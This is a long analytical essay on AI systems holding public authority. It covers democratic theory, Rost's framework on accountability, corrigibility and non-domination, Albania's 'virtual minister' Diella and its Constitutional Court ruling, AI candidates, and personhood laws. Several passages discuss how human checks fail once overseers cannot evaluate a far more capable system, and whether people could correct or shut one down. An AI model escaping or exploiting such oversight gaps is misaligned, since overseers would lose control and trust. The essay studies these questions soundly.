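Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, relies less on doubts about expertise. He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and the common good, and argues that each person has a fundamental interest in having her judgement respected when they do. A society that wants to treat its members as equals must therefore do so in a way that each of them can see. Christiano (2011) calls this public equality in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Constitution of Equality* stresses that ordinary people, not only experts, must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals.

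Democracy meets this requirement by giving everyone an equal say. A resident who loses a vote on a bypass can still see that her vote counted as much as anyone's. If an AI system made the decision, it might weigh her interests as carefully as her neighbour's, or more carefully than any councillor would. But she would have to trust that it had done so, and would have had no say in what counted as a fair balance.

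On this view, the value of an equal say does not come from its results, so cutting the number of bad decisions from 20 to 12 cannot make up for losing it. The argument is most open to attack here, because if the eight extra mistakes put houses on a flood plain, the families who live in them may not think that a visible equal say was worth it. Christiano does accept, however, that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it clearly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, for example by barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two.

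The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Christiano thinks an equal say is especially fitting when people have roughly equal stakes in how their whole society develops. Everyone in a city has a stake in its zoning rules, but a single porch matters mostly to the person who wants it and the people next door. Residents can have an equal say over the building code without voting on each porch.

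### Obeying a machine and standing below a person

Niko Kolodny's work on hierarchy suggests that rule by a machine might be less objectionable than rule by a person in at least one respect. Kolodny thinks that people object to being ruled mainly because it makes them inferior, meaning that they stand below another person in a social hierarchy. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out this view to compare it with Pettit's own. One person can be inferior to another by being under the other's power, by having less power than the other over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason. Kolodny holds that these relations can exist only between individual human beings who actually deal with each other. He thinks it is close to a category mistake to say that someone ranks below a collective body such as a company.

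If that is right, people probably cannot rank below a machine either. So if being ruled is wrong because it places people below whoever rules them, an AI system may be unable to wrong people in this way. A skipper who plans her day around a tide table does not feel humiliated by it. Likewise, an applicant who has to obey a permit program might keep the standing that she would lose if she had to flatter an official who enjoyed making people wait.

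Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a similar argument from domination, an idea central to Pettit's work. A person dominates someone if he has the uncontrolled power to interfere with her choices, even if he is too kind to use it. Sparks and Jayaram argue that officials with discretion dominate citizens even under democratic laws. Their example is a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague and courts often defer to the officer, so people on the street depend on what he decides. An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's account it cannot dominate anyone, and its decisions would not depend on mood or on how politely people treated it.

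The obvious reply is that people own, train and configure the machine. If a mayor chose the permit program's settings, residents would be subordinate to her, or to the engineer who could change those settings, and the program would make this harder to notice. The two theories differ when control is hidden. Pettit explains that inferiority, in Kolodny's sense, exists only if the people involved are aware of the difference in power, whereas someone can be dominated without knowing it. An engineer who secretly controlled the program might therefore dominate the whole city without anyone feeling inferior.

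Sparks and Jayaram anticipate this objection. They answer first that fixed settings are better than case-by-case favours, because people can at least learn the rules and plan around them. They also accept that this is not enough. In their view, a bank's lending algorithm merely carries out the bankers' will, because customers have no say over it and cannot contest its decisions. A public system would avoid this if the people's representatives introduced it, if citizens could contest its decisions, and if it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly apply to the humans around the machine, so if a city met them, much of the credit would go to its elections and appeals.

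They also consider an objection from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who argues that domination does not need a dominator. An armed mugger in a park can overpower both men and women, but in a sexist society only the men can count on the law to punish him. Gädeke concludes that the unequal law dominates women even when no mugger appears. A machine that applied this law with perfect consistency would not free them from that domination.

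The case is weaker still for today's proposals. Sparks and Jayaram defend systems that administer, enforce or adjudicate laws, whereas an AI member of a council would help make them. They also assume that the machine leaves no room for discretion, but a modern language model has something like discretion, since it can interpret a vague standard in several ways and a small change in its instructions can alter the result. If such a model replaced the police officer, his moods would no longer affect the decision, but people on the street would still not know what counted as suspicious.

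### Central banks and courts

Democracies already give binding power to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates that affect mortgages, and judges strike down laws that elected legislators passed. A supporter of AI seats can reasonably ask why a machine should need more democratic approval than a central bank.

A parliament might create a central bank partly for its expertise, and partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation for later. But the bank's lawful authority comes from a statute. The example shows that unelected people may hold authority, but not that being right is enough to confer it.

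Courts are a better precedent for the supporter, since Christiano thinks that only results can justify letting them overturn laws. He asks whether judges reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He calls this mainly an empirical question and isn't sure that American courts do this. Even a court that does is second best, he thinks, because it would have been better if the assembly had decided properly in the first place.

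Nothing in that test obviously requires a human judge, so an AI system could in principle take it, but it would be hard to pass. Suppose that 10 laws in every 1,000 violate public equality, and that a system strikes down 9 of them but also one in twenty of the rest. It would overturn about 50 acceptable laws to stop 9 bad ones. A system with the same error rate would do much less damage if it referred the laws it flagged to human judges instead of striking them down itself.

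Unelected human bodies also come with checks that a legislature would have to rebuild for a machine. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026), who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, lists the checks on central banks. The banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their leaders have to testify before legislators, and politicians can choose new leaders. These checks work because the gap in ability between central bankers and legislators is modest. With help from staff economists, legislators can tell whether a bank is meeting its inflation target and whether its excuses are any good. Rost adds that the checks work separately, so if a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question it and politicians can still replace its governor.

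### Rost's six dimensions

Rost turns this comparison into a framework with six dimensions, and treats failure on any one as enough to reject a proposal. He applies the framework first to existing institutions, then to an imaginary AI system that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited mandate, human overrides and regular renewal. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

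| Dimension | Question | Existing example and finding | Finding for the far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Why does ability give a right to rule? | COMPAS, sentencing software: judges may consult it, but its workings stay secret | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks: largely pass | Fails for now; technical progress could help |
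| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers: can work, but the powers tend to grow | Unsolved; technical progress could help |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control it? | European Commission: many checks, weak political opposition | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws: they can delay but not block | Fails; better design could help |
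| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial rules after 2008: more safeguards, many old weaknesses | Fails; better design could help |

The Roman dictatorship shows how limited power can work. In 458 BC the Senate made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He could have served six months, but he won in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the success of such arrangements to conditions outside the office. The dictator was not vastly more able than everyone else, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences for staying.

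Rost mainly argues that a large gap in ability changes the kind of problem, because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled can roughly follow each other's thinking. He distinguishes reasoning people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. COMPAS has the first problem because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, and disclosure would solve it. A system that decided well because it reasoned in ways no human could follow would have the second problem, and forcing it to reason like a human would remove its advantage.

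Once overseers cannot understand the system, citizens cannot judge its justifications, legislators cannot tell whether its testimony makes sense, and courts cannot tell whether it has exceeded its powers. Its track record isn't much help either. Raz's test requires people to know whether they do better by obeying, but the system would change the conditions they wanted to measure and might understand the flaws in their measurements better than they did. Its mandate would also tend to grow, because each time it outperformed a human institution, legislators would have a sensible reason to give it another task.

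Part of this result follows from a definition. Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so the checks that rely on evaluation must fail. A related charge is that democratic standards would condemn any such system in advance. Rost answers it by showing that the same standards give varied results for existing bodies. His answer is fair, but it doesn't show how large a gap has to be before it counts as radical. People can also often check a result that they could not have produced. A city engineer who could not have designed a drainage scheme can still see whether the streets flood. Rost accepts something close to this when he suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes, and using several systems that check each other.

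The gap between the council, with its 20 bad decisions, and the system, with its 12, is far from radical. The council can examine the system's mistakes, and in the example it can spot some of them in advance. The same is probably true of most building permit decisions. Rost's argument matters more for the system that supporters hope to have later, one so capable that overruling it would nearly always be a mistake. By then the council could not easily tell whether the system was still that reliable.

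### What would move each side

A supporter who relies on Raz makes claims that evidence could refute. She should change her mind if the council does better with the system as an adviser than with the system in charge, or if the remaining mistakes affect a few people who would be better off under the council. She should also worry if the ranking reverses whenever the judges change. A city could check its records for all of this, although measuring a system's reliability raises further problems.

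Someone who agrees with Estlund should be more willing to accept an AI system's authority when the standard of success is so widely shared, and the system so clearly better at meeting it, that no reasonable person could doubt its advantage. Operating flood gates fits that description better than deciding on school closures. Someone who agrees with Christiano would reject an AI legislature however few errors it made, but might accept a machine that protected people's equal vote if it proved as reliable as he asks courts to be.

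People who care most about hierarchy should be reassured by evidence that no official, engineer or company could steer the system for private ends. If someone can, the supporter's argument from inferiority fails. Rost would worry less if ordinary overseers showed they could catch serious errors planted in the work of a system much more capable than they are. If they kept missing the errors, the system's good record would be a weaker reason to trust it, because the people who compiled the record might have missed similar errors.

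## Albania's virtual minister and the Constitutional Court

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that an AI system called Diella would decide every public tender. He expected it to make better decisions than officials because it would take no bribes. Opposition deputies challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court and lost in October 2026, partly because the court found that Diella, the "virtual minister", was not a minister.

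### From assistant to virtual minister

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request official documents and other public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the portal and built the assistant. Microsoft helped build it, according to the Associated Press report *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), published by Courthouse News. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian costume.

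The Albanian government's draft AI strategy describes Diella as an assistant for electronic services. The government credits the e-Albania portal with saving more than €620 million, mainly in fees and travel, and 8.5 million days of people's time over five years. If those figures are right, the portal has been a great success, but they cover the digitisation of public services as a whole, so they are not evidence that an AI assistant can judge bids for a contract.

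Rama gave Diella a much larger role on 11 September 2025, when he presented his new cabinet at a meeting of his Socialist Party, which had won a big election victory in May. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* reports that he called it the first member of the government "virtually created by artificial intelligence". He said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Taken literally, this would have made Diella a sole decision-maker, the highest of the five roles between tool and ruler.

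A tender can be corrupted in several ways. An official can write the specification to suit a friend's company, throw out a rival's bid over a missing stamp, or leak the other firms' prices. Software that applied the same rules to every bid would make it harder to reject a rival unfairly, but it would do little about a specification that already favoured the friend.

### What Diella has done since

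Diella's best-known appearance as virtual minister was a speech on 18 September 2025, when parliament met to hear the new government's programme and Rama gave Diella the floor. Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?*, a Deutsche Welle article, describes a digital figure with a soft synthetic voice on the screens in the hall. The debate ended within minutes, with deputies shouting, banging tables and walking out.

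The speech included a complaint that some people had called Diella unconstitutional for not being human, and a claim that the real danger to constitutions came from "the inhumane decisions of those in power". Dawn reported that it was unclear where the speech came from or how the video was made. A speechwriter may have written all of it, so the speech is not evidence of what the system can do.

Rama had to fit Diella's speech into his own speaking time, which would presumably not have been necessary for a real minister. According to Koha's *Diella speaks in the Assembly*, he told deputies that the presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities.

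Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella than the one he had announced. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the launch of a platform for start-up companies, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He said it only processes data and gives quick answers, and that nobody had given it the responsibility to govern. The Constitutional Court similarly called Diella an instrument for processing data in procurement and tender procedures.

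These accounts suggest, but do not prove, that Diella has not decided any tender. Rama was answering critics, and the court was examining two decrees, not the government's tender files. A firm answer would require the award decisions made since September 2025, which would show who signed each award, what the software had recommended, and how often officials departed from its recommendation.

A system that only processes data can still have a lot of power. Suppose five firms bid to resurface a road, the software marks two bids as incomplete, and a busy official compares only the other three. Legally, the official chose the winner, but the software eliminated two of the firms. If one of those two had offered the lowest price and its paperwork was in order, the town will pay too much.

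Rama's smaller version also weakens his original promise, because a corrupt official can ignore Diella's analysis. Diella might still help by leaving a record that an auditor could check, but that would be much less than the promised tenders completely free of corruption.

### What the two decrees did

President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees that mention Diella, the virtual minister of artificial intelligence. Decree 331, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister. Decree 333, of 15 September, appointed Albania's cabinet, the Council of Ministers. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that the disputed passages made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella.

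An ordinary appointment gives a named person an office. These passages instead made Rama responsible for Diella. That did not appoint Diella to an office, just as a decree making a transport minister responsible for building a railway would not appoint the railway.

Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the decrees as covering 16 ministries and creating a virtual ministry led by an AI minister, Diella. The Constitutional Court later found that no such ministry existed. It reasoned that a ministry has an organisational structure, its own assets and independent legal responsibility for its actions, and that Diella had none of these.

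The decrees did name a person who answers for the system, as opponents of machine authority ask. Rama answers for Diella, even though it has no vote. Nobody is named to answer for SKAI, which votes on the board of a Kazakh fund. But a prime minister answers for almost everything the government does, so voters who disliked how Diella handled one road contract would have to weigh that against taxes, hospitals and the rest of his record.

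### The deputies' challenge

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down both passages. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. They also argued that the president had upset the separation of powers and bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

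The court took up the case on 26 May 2026, using documents rather than an oral hearing. It rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published its full reasons on 9 November. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) and Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the October announcement.

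In that text the court noted that it had never considered a question about artificial intelligence. It held that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal rules for exercising public powers or for holding people responsible and accountable. It said a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" those powers. The court based this on the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do.

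Each of the four verbs would rule out something different in a tender. Diella could not acquire the power to award contracts just because the government called it a minister. A prime minister with no legal power to choose the winner of a city's tender would not gain it by owning the software that ranks the bids. The official who does have the power could not hand it to the software, and the software's score could not replace the official's decision.

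This is the clearest statement in the case, but its legal weight is uncertain. The court made it before considering whether it could review the decrees, and then rejected the request on narrower grounds. Later judges might treat it as a firm rule or only as guidance.

### Three grounds under Article 131

Article 131 of the Albanian constitution lists the kinds of cases that the Constitutional Court may decide. The court considered three of them and found that the deputies' request did not fit any.

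| Part of Article 131 | What the court may review | Why the request failed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter c | Whether normative acts of central and local bodies comply with the constitution and international agreements | The passages were not normative |
| Letter ç | Disputes over powers between branches of government | The deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed |
| Letter e | The eligibility, conflicting roles and election of constitutional office-holders | Diella is not an office-holder |

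A normative act, such as a speed limit, sets a general rule, while an individual act, such as the grant of a driving licence, applies to a particular person. According to JavaNews, the court reasoned that the disputed passages were individual because they were addressed to one person, the newly appointed prime minister. They set no general rules and did not by themselves create any new powers or structures.

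This reasoning is a little circular. The deputies complained that the decrees had created a new structure and a new responsibility, and the court declined to review the complaint partly because, in its view, the decrees had created no new structure or powers. That view helps the deputies in one respect, since the government would now struggle to cite the decrees as the source of any power for Diella.

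The second ground was standing, meaning the right to bring a particular kind of case. Parliament has 140 seats, so the 39 deputies were more than the one-fifth who may challenge a normative act. But in a dispute over powers, the applicant's own powers must be at stake, and the court found that the deputies had not identified any of their constitutional powers that the president had infringed.

The court added that a dispute of this kind can exist even if the bodies involved deny it, because it depends on how one body's conduct may affect another's powers. The deputies had complained of interference with the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament, and presumably those bodies could have brought the case themselves. But Rama had no reason to complain about a responsibility he wanted, and his party had just won the parliamentary election. A real dispute over powers might therefore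 never reach the court.

On the third ground, which bears most directly on whether a machine can hold office, the court found that Diella was not a constitutional office-holder, whatever the decrees called it, so there was no appointment to review. Letter e covers ministers, so if Diella had been one, the court could have considered whether it was eligible. Article 103 of the constitution allows anyone who can be elected as a deputy to be appointed a minister, and Diella would presumably have failed that test because a program cannot stand for parliament.

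Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's November reasons, which describe the virtual minister as an AI program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity, cannot act independently in law and has no rights of its own. The court agreed with the deputies that a program does not qualify as a minister. It therefore concluded that the rules on ministers' eligibility and conflicting roles did not apply to the program, and the deputies lost on this ground.

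Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, they argued that the court should have struck down the passages as unconstitutional. They must therefore have thought that the court could review the decrees on at least one ground. There is a reasonable case for that view, because a decree is a formal act of state. If a president can put the word "minister" in one without any court examining it, the constitutional rules for appointing ministers protect people less than they appear to.

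### Why the ruling did not make Diella a minister

Some headlines made the result look like a victory for Diella. Veritas announced that Diella was staying in government, and Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) referred to an appointment. The decrees remain in force, but they make Rama responsible for a piece of software.

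The Albanian Constitutional Court's refusal to annul the virtual minister's appointment does not establish that an AI system can be a minister. If a mayor called the town's flood alarm a deputy mayor, a court could refuse to annul the appointment because an alarm holds no office, and that would not mean alarms can be deputy mayors. The Albanian court refused for a similar reason.

24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court treated setting up the platform as within the prime minister's powers, but found that the platform has no legal personality and performs no public functions. Rama may therefore keep Diella and presumably go on calling it a minister, but that title gives it no lawful authority.

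The court also did not decide whether Albania could change its law to give an AI system real power. Its statement that a tool cannot create or transfer public powers concerns the effects of using AI. If parliament passed a law that let a program award contracts below a certain value, the power would come from the law, and the court would have to decide whether the constitution allows such a law. The opposition could challenge it more easily than the decrees, because a law lays down general rules and one-fifth of deputies may contest it.

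### If Diella's work affected a tender

A more likely test is a dispute over a particular contract. For example, a building firm might lose a tender for a school because Diella's analysis marked its bid as non-compliant. If the firm believed the software had misread a certificate, it could ask a court to cancel the award.

The judge would first need to know who had made the decision. If Diella had chosen the winner and officials had only published the result, the Constitutional Court's statement would give the firm a strong argument that nobody with lawful authority had decided. If an official had read the analysis, checked the certificate and agreed, the firm would have an ordinary complaint about a mistake.

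In the hardest case, which falls between these two, an official signs the award after spending a minute on the analysis. The Constitutional Court did not say how much checking the law requires, whether a losing firm may see the analysis, or who must pay for an error. The decrees make Rama responsible for how Diella works, but the public body buying the school would normally award the contract. That body could blame the software, and the prime minister's office could reply that the body had signed the award.

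Albanian law gave little specific guidance on such questions when the Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH) and the research centre SCiDEV examined it in December 2025 (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025). They found that the existing instruments gave technical guidance without clear legal duties, and provided no mechanisms for oversight, responsibility or assessing the effects on human rights. The state's methodology for using AI was not binding, and the national AI strategy was still a draft. In the Deutsche Welle article that Vox News carried, Semanaj argued that a country that builds AI systems "must also build institutions to monitor and control them".

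### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Anila Bisha, an Albanian film and theatre actor, was suing the government over Diella's face and voice. She alleges that the state used her likeness without permission to create the virtual minister, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026). Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she filed the case at the Administrative Court in Tirana against defendants including the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company.

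These are Bisha's claims, and the February reports came before any judgment. If she had agreed to some use of her image, the court would need to decide whether her agreement covered a virtual member of the government as well as an assistant on a website. Someone might let a service that helps people find a birth certificate use her face but object to representing a politician's anti-corruption campaign.

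The lawsuit shows how legal responsibility for Diella works in practice, though it has no bearing on whether Diella can hold office. Bisha had to sue the public bodies behind Diella because the system itself has no legal personality, money or rights. A contractor who lost a tender would have to do the same.

### The corruption investigation

Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* refers to corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a cover for a plan to embezzle money.

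An investigation shows only that prosecutors have suspicions, and Sula's charge is a journalist's allegation, not a court's finding. Convicting people at AKSHI would not prove that Diella had manipulated a tender, because the crime might concern other contracts, and acquitting them would not show that the software works well.

The investigation does bear on Rama's promise that tenders would be free of corruption. As with SKAI, a contractor might try to bribe the people who control the software. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check the agency's work, whatever the investigators conclude about its staff.

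Tender records would be a better guide to whether Diella has reduced corruption than the speech in parliament or the scandal. If it has worked, fewer tenders should attract only one bidder, winning prices should fall relative to official estimates, and reviewers should uphold fewer complaints from losing firms. Auditors would also have to compare tenders in which officials used Diella with similar ones in which they did not, because other reforms or a stronger economy could produce the same improvements.

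## What other law says about machines in office and machine decisions

Albania's Constitutional Court found that Diella held no office, but the law in most places treats whether a machine may hold an office separately from whether its output may bind people. In Germany, for example, a tax office's computer can issue a binding assessment that no official has read, even though no computer could sit in parliament.

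### Two candidates in 2024

In June 2024 Victor Miller of Cheyenne, Wyoming, filled in the form to run for mayor and wrote "VIC" as the candidate, according to Denver7's *Man vying for Cheyenne mayoral seat wants to be humble meat avatar*. VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a chatbot built on ChatGPT. As its "meat avatar", Miller would legally be the mayor, but VIC would make all the decisions.

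Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, asked the city to reject the application. He argued that a candidate must be a "qualified elector" and therefore a real person (News Letter Journal, *Can voters elect AI mayor*). But the city clerk, Kristina Jones, thought the candidacy was legitimate and let it stand (Wolfson 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*).

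The county clerk, Debra Lee, then put the name Victor Miller on the ballot. In *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, Lee (2024) explained that Wyoming may let a candidate use the name people generally know him by. People did not generally know Miller as VIC, and in his interviews he had always distinguished himself from it. Lee also said that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter.

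*AI Serving Elected Office*, by the technology lawyer Gregory Miller, explains that Wyoming's definition also requires a qualified elector to be a US citizen and a genuine resident of the state, to have registered to vote, and to be at least 18 on election day. ChatGPT was less than two years old, so it could not meet the age requirement. Victor Miller won 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, in the August primary and came fourth of the six named candidates, according to the election-night count in Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024).

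In Britain's general election that July, the ballot paper in Brighton Pavilion did carry a machine's name. Rappler reported that Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as "AI Steve". He chaired Neural Voice, the company behind the chatbot of that name, according to Euronews' *Meet AI Steve* (2024). The chatbot would talk to voters at any hour and draft policies, which 500 human "validators" would vet.

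The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, said that the member of parliament would be the elected candidate and not "any AI generated application they choose to use", according to Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar*. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* lists the candidate as "AI, Steve", with "AI" in place of a surname. He received 179 votes (0.3%) and finished last of eight candidates.

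The ballot named the man in Cheyenne and the machine in Brighton, but under the law in both places, only the man could have taken office.

### A human who promises to obey

Under Miller's plan, an eligible human would hold office and do what VIC decides. The rules on eligibility do not prevent this, even if VIC itself is ineligible.

Miller tried again in 2026, for the US Senate, and applied to appear on the Republican primary ballot as just "Victor". Gray's office asked him to resubmit the form and clarify that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot. He never submitted an application that met the rules, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). On 29 May a federal court refused to grant emergency relief because it thought Miller was unlikely to win his case. He then amended his complaint, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary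 of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

Miller's lawsuit is mostly about his name. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) lists eleven claims, including that Gray violated Miller's freedom of speech by making him add his surname. A ruling for Miller would therefore not establish that a senator may let software decide how to vote. Miller's nephew, Landon Miller, made the same pledge and registered for a city council race without difficulty.

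If Landon Miller won, he would hold all of the seat's lawful authority. Courts do not generally enforce campaign promises, so he could ignore the AI system and his votes would still count. If he always obeyed it, the system would have a councillor's power without his authority. It would lose that power if he died or resigned, because it could not inherit the seat. A supplier could also end the arrangement while he was still in office by shutting the system down. OpenAI shut down VIC in 2024, and Miller has since worked on a custom system.

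Administrative law has a partial remedy. In Britain, Australia and other common-law countries, when a statute gives an official discretion, she must exercise it personally, and a court can set aside a decision she made at someone else's dictation. An official who granted or refused licences purely because a chatbot told her to would risk losing in court. But the rule covers officials who apply the law, not legislators, who routinely vote as their party tells them without courts setting those votes aside.

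### State laws that deny AI personhood

VIC's campaign had more effect on legislators than on voters. According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of a Tennessee bill wanted to exclude AI from the legal definition of a person, and cited AI chief executives and AI candidates in Wyoming and abroad as reasons. The bill became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick says it excludes AI from the definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person".

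| State | Status of the measure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March and a Senate committee in April, but apparently did not become law |
| Ohio | In a House committee as of April |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending as of June |
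| Kentucky | A representative announced a bill in September |

Most of these dates come from *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost's survey of such laws in The Regulatory Review. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* gives the votes in Oklahoma. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that in June the bill's sponsor was talking about bringing back new versions of some of his AI proposals. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) is the source for the Kentucky measure.

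Most sponsors of bills to deny AI legal personhood seem to worry more about companies that blame their software than about machines in office. Ohio's sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to say "it is the human who transgressed", according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Some legislatures hardly considered AI. Washington's sponsor was responding to a city whose voters had given a river legal rights, and his bill would deny legal status to AI along with weather and atmospheric gases.

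Rost objects that these laws settle the question permanently, since none of them expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban to keep it. "Permanently" is too strong, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute at any time. But repeal takes effort, and an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the ban when AI systems have changed.

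These laws matter less for public office than their sponsors suggest. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but they can't run for mayor. If an office requires a citizen of a certain age, an AI would be ineligible even if it were a legal person, so denying it personhood adds little. Tennessee's definition would matter for a post that a statute opens to any "person", such as a seat on an advisory board. It would not stop a state agency from using software to calculate a benefit, because software doesn't have to be a legal person to be used that way.

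### Company boards

Company law often excludes machines more directly. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its public companies. British law requires at least one human director and allows companies to fill other seats, but an AI system is neither a human being nor a company. A British firm could therefore let a system like Kazakhstan's SKAI attend and speak at board meetings, but not vote as a director.

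Ohio's pending House Bill 469 would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity and would void any such appointment. A Missouri House of Representatives summary of a pending bill describes the same bar.

Voiding an appointment can cause trouble for other people. If a board approved a loan by four votes to three and one of the four came from a program, the lender might discover years later that the board had never approved it. British law treats the acts of a wrongly appointed director as valid to protect outsiders, but the rule refers to the acts of a "person", so the lender might not be able to rely on it.

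### Germany's rule on fully automated decisions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. An administrative act is a binding official decision in a particular case, such as a permit or a fine. The authority may automate it only if a legal provision allows this for that kind of decision and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

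An authority has discretion when the law provides that it "may" do something if certain facts are present. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its judgment in applying a standard, such as when it grades an exam or decides whether a civil servant is suitable for promotion. A parking permit to which every resident of a zone is legally entitled involves neither. Permission to build higher than the zoning plan allows involves discretion, so software alone could not grant or refuse it.

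The Act also requires the authority to take into account any relevant information a person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. In practice, an official usually has to look at the case.

Section 35a suits the software of 2017, which followed fixed rules, better than a language model. A model's main advantage is that it can weigh messy facts, but the section excludes it from many of the decisions where that would help. This is probably deliberate. When a statute leaves no choice, the legislature has already decided and the computer only applies the result. German law leaves any remaining choice to a person whom a superior can instruct and a court can question.

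The line between the two is blurred because many statutes use vague words, such as "reliable", that courts interpret without deferring to officials. German lawyers do not count applying such words as discretion. Section 35a might therefore let software decide whether a restaurant owner is reliable, if another law allowed it, even though that decision takes a good deal of judgement.

### Treating a computer's decision as an official's

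Australian legislation often uses the legal fiction that an official made a decision that a computer program made. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the secretary of the department arrange for computer programs, under the secretary's control, to make decisions that the secretary could make, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The Migration Act has a similar clause for the immigration minister, and another that lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working properly.

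A deeming clause of this kind establishes whom a claimant can appeal against, but not why she lost. The secretary never considered her case, so someone has to reconstruct the reasons from the program's rules and data. That is fairly easy with a formula and much harder with a language model, whose own explanation may not describe how it reached the result.

Without such a clause, an official letter may contain no decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian Taxation Office had sent a taxpayer a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by a set date. The letter said this figure included the interest on his debt, and he paid it. The office later told him he still owed interest. An official had typed details into a computer template, which generated the letter, and the office argued that nobody had decided to cancel the interest.

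Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed, holding that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that agencies already automate many decisions and that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up.

The majority's test awkwardly allows the office to disown a letter it had sent and the taxpayer had relied on. But it also prevents public money from being lost through a typing error. The test matters for AI in government because it means a model's output is not a decision until a person adopts it or a statute makes it one.

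### Robodebt

When the law treats a computer's decision as an official's, the decision is lawful only if the official had the power to make it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people without the legal power to do so.

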